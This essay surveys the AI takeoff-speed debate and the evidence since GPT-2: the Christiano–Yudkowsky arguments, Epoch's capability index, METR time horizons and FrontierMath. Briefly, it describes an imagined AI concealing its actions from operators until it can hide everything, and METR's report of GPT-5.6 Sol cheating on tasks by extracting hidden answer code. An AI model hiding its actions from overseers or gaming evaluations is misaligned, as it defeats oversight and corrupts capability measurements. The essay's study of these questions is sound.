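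A model can learn to solve a single type of problem suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs for a puzzle game about sorting robots. They invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen it before. At first, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. They then gave it partial credit for each test that a program passed, which improved its programs but produced almost no complete solutions. After they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

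Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it is closer to abrupt learning because the model had not already mastered its training puzzles. Counting only complete solutions probably also made the rise look steeper. Even so, the model went from solving none of these puzzles to solving nearly all of them. The researchers saw similar jumps in models of other sizes and on other kinds of problem.

The gap between easy and hard problems seems to matter. According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a model that learns from problems of increasing length gets stuck for a long time and then improves rapidly if each level is much harder than the one before. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh studied a path-finding task that their model never solved at first. The model eventually learned the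 task when they added easier examples, although several more elaborate training methods failed.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that chance also plays a part, using small models that played a text game. A key usually opens a chest in the game, but some chests need a hammer instead, so after the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. The game had nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. The researchers first trained the models on games in which players rarely switched tools in time, then used reinforcement learning to see whether the models would learn to switch. In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned none of the rules. It learned all nine in 53 runs, and only some of them in the other 19. The successful models had learned a general habit of trying the other tool, which they applied even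 to obstacles where they had hardly ever tried it before.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate the odds of this jump before training began. The models trained on groups of attempts at the same problem, and a model could learn the habit from a group only if at least one attempt switched tools and succeeded. The researchers used each model's behavior before training to calculate how many such groups to expect during the run. When they expected about 10, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. With 35 it learned in half the runs, and with 80 in nine out of ten. When they gave 20 runs four or eight times as much training on a switch that no model had learned before, this rule predicted 15.1 successes, and there were 15. In each run the model still either learned the habit or didn't, but its chances rose smoothly with the amount of training. The largest of these models had only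 85 million parameters, and this method, like Howe's, works only if researchers already know what to look for.

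## Must a mediocre general system come before a good one?

Experiments on training show that individual abilities can form abruptly while a model improves smoothly overall. These experiments don't settle whether a system that is good at everything could arrive without a mediocre one before it. Forecasters have debated that question since long before GPT-2, mostly using arguments from economics, evolution and the history of technology.

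In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, debated how quickly AI would change the world. Hanson expected the change to take decades, as the Industrial Revolution had, while Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) describes how Paul Christiano later took over the gradual side, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

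### Christiano's argument

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build it first. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still have almost as large an effect. If both claims are true, extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed greatly. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

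His definition of a slow takeoff requires world output (the total value of goods and services produced) to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He also expects it to double over eight years before it doubles over two.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 25 years (the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
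| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

This "slow" takeoff could still be very fast. Suppose output grows by 3% one year, then by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over the next four. Over those four years it multiplies by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.4, which meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff even if output doubles the following year. In about five years, the economy would have gone from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

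World output is also a crude measure. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes much cheaper, and the price of everything else stays the same. The same money buys about 1.8 times as much as before if those things become ten times cheaper, and just under twice as much if they become ten thousand times cheaper. The second world would surely be much stranger than the first, but output measured this way would be only about 10% higher.

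### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually come first, but thinks they often don't matter. For example, the uranium pile that produced the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction had earlier fallen just short of one, but only for about an hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

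Yudkowsky argues that a small change in technology can greatly change what a system can do, and that a small difference in ability can greatly affect the world. By his account, AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did it well enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. He also imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes. To avoid getting caught, it would do nothing if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, but it would act once it was certain it could hide everything.

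Progress could therefore look smooth in hindsight, once people knew what to measure, even if it did not look smooth at the time. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Nuclear reactions are the standard example of such a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that everything depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is k, then after n generations the number of neutrons has multiplied by

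k^n

After 1,000 generations, a thousand neutrons have almost certainly died out if k is 0.99, but have grown to about 21 million if k is 1.01. Adding a little uranium raises k smoothly from one value to the other.

But physicists could measure k as they built the Chicago pile, so they knew roughly when the reaction would start. Nobody has a similar number for general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them. They take this uncertainty as a reason to act early, but it is a weaker reason to expect a jump.

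Christiano argues mostly from how often sudden jumps happen. He says that when a goal is obviously valuable and many people are spending heavily on it, most progress is gradual by most measures. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. Forecasters can then watch the two approaches' smooth performance curves get closer. Christiano accepts that an obscure technology sometimes overtakes everything else, but he thinks this accounts for a small share of progress. There were excellent physical reasons to expect a jump with nuclear weapons, and he hasn't heard equally good ones for AI.

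The historical record supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky, since AI Impacts found few large jumps and hardly any in broad measures of value. Yudkowsky's cases show that jumps are possible, but he picked them because they were abrupt. Alexander calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering analogies and there are enough of them to support any conclusion.

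Another reason Yudkowsky doubts the economic definition is that regulators can keep a useful system off the market for years, so weaker AI might hardly affect output even if it worked well. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because most of the delay comes after the design. He therefore expects output to stay close to its trend until very powerful AI ends the world abruptly. This objection would hold even if a mediocre general system came first.

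### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump in intelligence itself is human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans build nuclear plants. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with fairly unremarkable results, and then quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans.

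The transition from chimpanzee to human took about seven million years, which is short compared with the 500 million years since animals became common. If AI research since 1955 corresponded to those 500 million years, the transition would take about one year. Alexander calls this comparison forced, but it shows that a change can have many intermediate stages and still be too quick for a four-year doubling.

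Christiano admits that the case is awkward for him. He replies that evolution selected for whatever helped chimpanzees to survive and breed, not for skill at science or technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better at inventing things may have been available but not selected for. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to leave such an easy improvement unused for long.

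Christiano adds that the more likely his explanation is, the less anyone can learn from apes. Let q be the probability that evolution would produce such a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly when people work on it directly. Seeing the leap can multiply the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/q. Someone who starts with a 25% belief in jumps has odds of 1 to 3. If q is 50%, those odds can rise to at most 2 to 3, or 40%. If q is 10%, they can rise to at most 10 to 3, or 77%. The disagreement is therefore largely about q, which nobody knows how to measure.

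A later discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, separates two parts of Christiano's reply. One commenter argues that even clumsy designers would produce continuous progress if they kept judging systems by how useful they were, so it doesn't matter whether people are cleverer designers than evolution.

Yudkowsky thinks this overlooks how human intelligence evolved. Evolution selected human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also design nuclear plants. Humans and chimpanzees differ by relatively few genes, so a fairly small change to a design can open up a huge range of new abilities at once. AI researchers might find such a change whether or not they are looking for it. He concedes that people were already training AI for generality and that programs like GPT-3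 were in a sense more general than an animal of similar sophistication, though he called this "a weirdly shallow kind of generality."

The growth of language models gives some support to Alexander's conclusion that the ape comparison shouldn't carry much weight. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-2, or about five quadruplings. The models became much better, but no single quadrupling had an effect like the one between chimpanzees and humans. A later one still could, because the quadrupling before the human one also gave little warning.

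A mediocre general system, GPT-2, has already come first, if "general" means able to attempt almost any task in writing. Yudkowsky could reply that GPT-2's shallow generality was the wrong kind, and that the deeper kind has yet to appear.

### How wide is the human range?

A mediocre general system might also not stay mediocre for long. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander begins with Yudkowsky's view that an ordinary person and Einstein are almost at the same point on the scale of intelligence, because their brains are nearly identical. People tend to imagine instead that a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein are spaced fairly evenly. On Yudkowsky's view, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

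Alexander found this convincing until he saw Katja Grace's data, which showed that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. That seems too long if people differ so little.

Alexander considers several explanations. One, from Grace, is that harmful mutations can make people differ widely in ability even if their brains share one design, just as breaking a random part of a machine can easily make it worse. Another is that human brains didn't evolve for chess, so a beginner plays with only a tiny part of the brain's power and does about as badly as anyone can. But driving uses eyesight and coordination, which brains did evolve for, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

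A third possibility is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average stays within the human range for a long time. Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average lands there so often.

He thinks the best explanation is that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. He gives mice a score of 10 on an invented scale, chimpanzees 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Suppose an AI project reaches 20 after five years and keeps gaining four points a year. It passes the average person after 25 years and Einstein after 50. But if its score doubles every five years, it goes from average to Einstein in five years. The time it takes to cross the human range therefore depends on the rate of progress as well as the width of the range in points.

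Alexander also sees a worrying side to this explanation. If evolution got so far beyond the apes so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky helped to write, makes the narrower claim that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction before far surpassing them. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

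This is compatible with Grace's data, because the distance from a weak professional to the world champion is a small part of the distance from a beginner to the champion. But it doesn't hold for chess. The usual minimum rating for a grandmaster is 2500 and Kasparov's was 2851, so programs gaining 55 points a year would need over six years to cover the difference. A general system could therefore spend decades below professional level, then a year or several years among professionals, depending on the task.

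### Could a new method bring a late jump?

Christiano's argument could hold for language models and still fail later if another kind of AI overtakes them. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects this to happen. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People can do such things with one brain design, which has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.

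Byrnes thinks that training a human-level system with this method would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. He expects that, after the method first looks important, it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at almost everything. That would take at most two years, and perhaps no time at all if the method first looked important and reached superintelligence in the same training run. In 2025, he guessed that the method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

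In his view, the mediocre stage would be short because the new method wouldn't learn by imitation. A language model gets a quick start by copying what people have written, but it is unclear how it could go far beyond what people know. A system that had to work everything out for itself would take a long time to become useful at all, but once it could reach human level, little would stop it from going further. His model for this is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without human examples. AI that improves AI could shorten the last stage, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

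He also answered the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He noted that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have been invented years earlier, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that many proofs take a lot of work to find but look elegant afterwards, and that a fairly simple learning method could stay undiscovered in the same way.

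A commenter on Byrnes's post applies Christiano's argument to the new method itself. Its first versions would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. Developers would run them in huge data centres, combine them with language models and add imitation wherever it helped. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would probably have a cruder system that could do large parts of AI research. The commenter says the basic idea behind language models is also simple enough to fit in a 30-page guide, but getting good results from it still took years of work.

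The commenter also questions the AlphaZero comparison. Judging by a closely related Go program, moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A developer that could quadruple its computation every year would need about two and a half to four years, but it could be much quicker if the data centres built for language models were already available. The size of this gap in computation seems more important than whether the method is simple.

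In reply to the general form of this objection, Byrnes says that anyone who wants to show that the takeoff will be smooth needs to name a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter suggests efficiency, which would take time to improve. Nobody can check this for a method that doesn't exist yet, but it is a specific answer and has precedents in chess and Go.

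Other researchers also think language models lack something essential but don't expect a sudden leap. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus repeated his 2022 objection that the measures that improve as models grow don't capture what matters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGI may use neural networks with many layers but won't be a language model. The obvious reply is that experts have often said language models could never do something that the models then did a year or two later. To avoid this problem, a critic needs to name an ability and a way to measure it in advance. Byrnes's company test meets that standard reasonably well.

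In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regrets using the word "plateau" to describe his view. He points out that each version of the chess engine Stockfish crushes the last, but chess engines aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more, so rising scores alone can't prove him wrong.

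Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) argues that a missing ingredient wouldn't mean a long wait. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In a common version, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important invention within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For something as important as modern deep learning, which was sixteen years old, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The method is very rough because it uses only one past interval and no information about the problem itself.

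He also expects the new method to take over where language models stop and continue at about the same rate, because companies won't bother with it while making language models bigger still works. If that stops working, they will try whatever ideas are available and then resume. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building up scale, which companies now have. This last point partly undermines his conclusion, because a company that could immediately give a new method enormous computing power might get a jump instead.

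### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their forecasts for the next few years were fairly similar. They did give odds that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Neither solved the sixth. Christiano had correctly predicted that an AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem by then, and had put the chance at only 4%.

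Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the win doubles the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only about 10% in Christiano's favour (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano had said beforehand that a win might raise his probability of a hard (fast and abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling the odds raises 30% to 46%, so his estimate was about right if the two men's odds reflected their theories of takeoff.

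They did so only in part. Yudkowsky based his figure mainly on his view that progress was harder to predict than Christiano thought, not on a threshold in mathematical ability. A slightly worse version also came first, as Christiano's argument would suggest. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. But both versions came earlier than Christiano expected, so the forecast is better evidence about the speed of progress than about the size of the steps.

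### Have events tested the theories yet?

People who follow the debate disagree about whether anything since 2018 counts as a test. Some argue that nothing does, because Christiano's prediction was about doublings of world output, and AI has had no discernible effect on world output so far. By that measure, takeoff hasn't begun. Others think it has begun, but differently from how people had pictured it. People had thought of takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but current systems do better than most people in some areas and speed up programming and mathematics, while remaining weak in other areas.

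The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Language models have improved publicly over several years, which looks more like what Christiano expected than a small team's sudden breakthrough. But Christiano also expected weaker AI to transform the economy before extremely powerful AI arrived. If superintelligence came soon, the economy would have hardly changed beforehand, as Yudkowsky predicted.

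In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. For a four-year doubling of output to finish by then, it would have to have started in late 2023. If output grew by 2.8% a year for three of those years, it would need to grow by 84% in the fourth. So if superintelligence does arrive within that year, it will almost certainly come before a four-year doubling has finished.

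That still wouldn't make it a fast takeoff by his definition, which compares two doublings of output and doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If factories, laws and shortages of equipment held back the effects of superintelligence, output could still take four years to double after it arrived, before first doubling in a single year.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about this delay. She thinks many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields from 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they then made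 in each calendar year. Two years of progress per calendar year would mean a much slower takeoff than a hundred, even if the AI itself had appeared overnight.

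## How have general models improved since GPT-2?

When Christiano and Yudkowsky began arguing, there were hardly any general models. We now have nearly eight years of results since GPT-2, and the simplest way to use them is to compare how successive models do on the same questions.

### Gary Marcus's lists

Marcus listed GPT-2's failures in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He first acknowledged that it wrote fluent sentences, kept to a topic, and correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens. It did worse with less famous places, giving Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. When given four plates with one cookie on each, it put the total at "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's own pilot benchmark. He concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches.

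Scott Alexander returned to the list in *My Bet* in June 2022. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It could now count the cookies, but when the speaker left some keys in a pub and went home, its answer was that the keys were in her purse. Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had by then published a second list, of failures by the original GPT-3. Alexander tried six of these prompts on the newer version and gave it 4.5 marks. The half mark was for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but realises that this is not normal.

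Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the programs had become more likely to answer correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He saw no sign that they had gained a model of the world, only that they had more text to imitate. Davis added that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the newer one had become worse at others. When Davis ran the whole second list, he found a much smaller improvement, because the newer model did better on some questions but worse on others.

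Davis's objection matters because these models choose their words partly at random. Suppose GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of answering any such question correctly, as on the pilot benchmark. If it retried nine questions it had failed, it would get about two right without having improved. But it would get five or more right only about 2% of the time, so Alexander's choice of questions probably doesn't explain his first result. It could explain more of the second, which used six questions and started from a better model.

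Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected the same. In 2023 a LessWrong user tried 15 of Marcus's problems that had defeated GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved them all. Particular errors have kept disappearing, as Alexander predicted, while critics have kept finding new ones, as Marcus predicted. Neither fact settles whether the models lack something fundamental. Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions. The child did only a little better than GPT-3 (73% against 63%), and presumably nobody would conclude that the child had no model of the world.

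The lists are too short, and the marking too coarse, to measure the size of each improvement, but the improvements look more like a few moderate steps over four years than one leap.

### One scale for many tests

A single test is useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero on it and later models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (37 in spring 2026) into one score for each model.

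The method resembles the Elo system for chess, with questions in place of opponents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on a comparable scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the results. Because some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, Epoch AI can put both tests on the same scale and compare models that have no useful test in common. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

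The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which Epoch AI estimates as a 90% acceleration. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. This gave developers two new ways to improve a model without making it bigger, since they could give it more of this training or let it write out more reasoning for each question.

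The dates don't match perfectly, since OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. But the scores are noisy enough that the break could easily have come some months later than April. Epoch AI also fitted a separate line to each kind of model, and found that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since that September, compared with 6 for the others.

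The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6, beating a twelve-week-old record by 6.6 points. The old rate of 8 points a year predicted a gain of 1.8. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of about seven months, or anywhere from two to nine given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score. The lasting change was in the rate of improvement, so this was mainly a trend break, with a small jump at the start.

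Since then, the record has risen in small, frequent steps. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it rose twelve times in 21 months. The largest gain was 6 points, by o1 in December 2024, and no other gain was much above 3. A typical gain was about 2 points, or two months of progress at the new rate.

### How general was the acceleration?

Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures: its index, METR's time horizon (explained below), the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, which is a much harder test than fitting points that are already known, and repeated the process with one more data point each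 time.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from these data whether progress is still speeding up or has settled at a new constant rate. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts five years out.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

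The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained hardest. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. This leaves a large gap in the evidence on the commenter's question, which was about something good at *everything*.

The acceleration may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that spends 1% of its computation budget on a method can multiply that amount by fifty and still have half the budget left for everything else. After that, spending on the method can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

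Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 20 to 30, but nothing guarantees that ten points on an AI index always represent the same amount of improvement. Stretching the top of the scale could turn a steady line into an accelerating one. Lewis therefore doubts that people can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", or even whether a given model was a big leap.

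I think this is right about the units, but we can still measure a jump by how long other models took to catch up, because stretching the scale never changes which of two models is ahead. No model without reasoning training matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five and a half months later. That is close to the seven months from the formula.

### Measuring models by the length of a task

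METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with more familiar units. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

First they pay skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have to rely on experts' estimates instead. Then they run the model on every task, usually six times. Finally they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t. It has the form

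chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The people being timed are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

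A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours by METR's first estimate, but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. From those two figures, the formula gives it a 92% chance of success on an eight-minute task, so it would fail about one such task in twelve. If the model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, like the models in the p^n calculation, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or four and a half hours. The real gap is far wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of about one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

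| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 seconds | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | about 5 hours | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours (revised) | 1.9 |

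METR changed its set of tasks over the years, so the last column is only a rough guide.

In March 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The number of doublings since GPT-2 is

log₂(57,600 seconds / 2 seconds) = 14.8

or about fifteen in seven years. The ends of the interval give 13.9 and 16.6, so even a large error at the top hardly changes the total.

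The same growth can be divided into any number of steps. A thousand improvements of just over 1% each, one every two and a half days, would also turn two seconds into 16 hours. The LessWrong commenter had allowed at least a century for that many steps, but on this measure it took seven years to get from GPT-2 to a program that can do some jobs that take a person two working days.

Growth also sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days from 2023 on.

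Part of that may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range at some point between 2022 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But they have kept up the pace well beyond 30 minutes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

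### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

Estimates of models' time horizons become very imprecise once the models can do most of the tasks in a set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could make the measured horizon much longer. A company could get those successes by training on similar problems.

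Even so, Cotra took the result seriously. In January 2026 she had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and a model reached half of that within weeks. Measured from Opus 4.5, the central estimate puts Opus 4.6 three months ahead of the post-2023 trend. The interval runs from two months behind to fourteen months ahead, and even fourteen months is far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

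Cheating caused a stranger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators marked such attempts:

| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
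|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | |

At the post-2023 rate, the difference between the top and bottom rows equals about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

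*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the length of tasks that models can finish has doubled sixteen times since GPT-2. These figures don't show the slowdown that some people expected in 2026.

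The update also tested models on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't imply the same horizon on all tasks.

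The time horizon has limits, but it is the best evidence for the possibility the commenter left out, that AI improves by many small steps in quick succession. Its trend also changed, probably in 2024, though Fithian's result makes it hard to tell by how much.

### FrontierMath

AI progress on one mathematics test must have seemed sudden to most people who checked the scores only twice. FrontierMath is a benchmark run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 holds its hardest problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

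Steady improvement could produce such a rise. If ability rose at a constant rate over those fourteen months and all the problems were equally hard, the formula behind the mathematics index would take a score from 5% at the start to 22% after three and a half months, 59% after seven, 88% after ten and a half and 97.6% at the end. Someone who checked only at the beginning, middle and end would see the models go from bad to middling to nearly perfect.

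The real scores may not have followed this path, because two scores cannot rule out a leap in between. The problems were also revised, which makes the first and last scores slightly less comparable. But steady, fast improvement would be enough to explain both scores, and the main index gains 16 points in about fourteen months. A narrow test also makes progress look more abrupt than it is, because models pass through its whole range of difficulty quickly.

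### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

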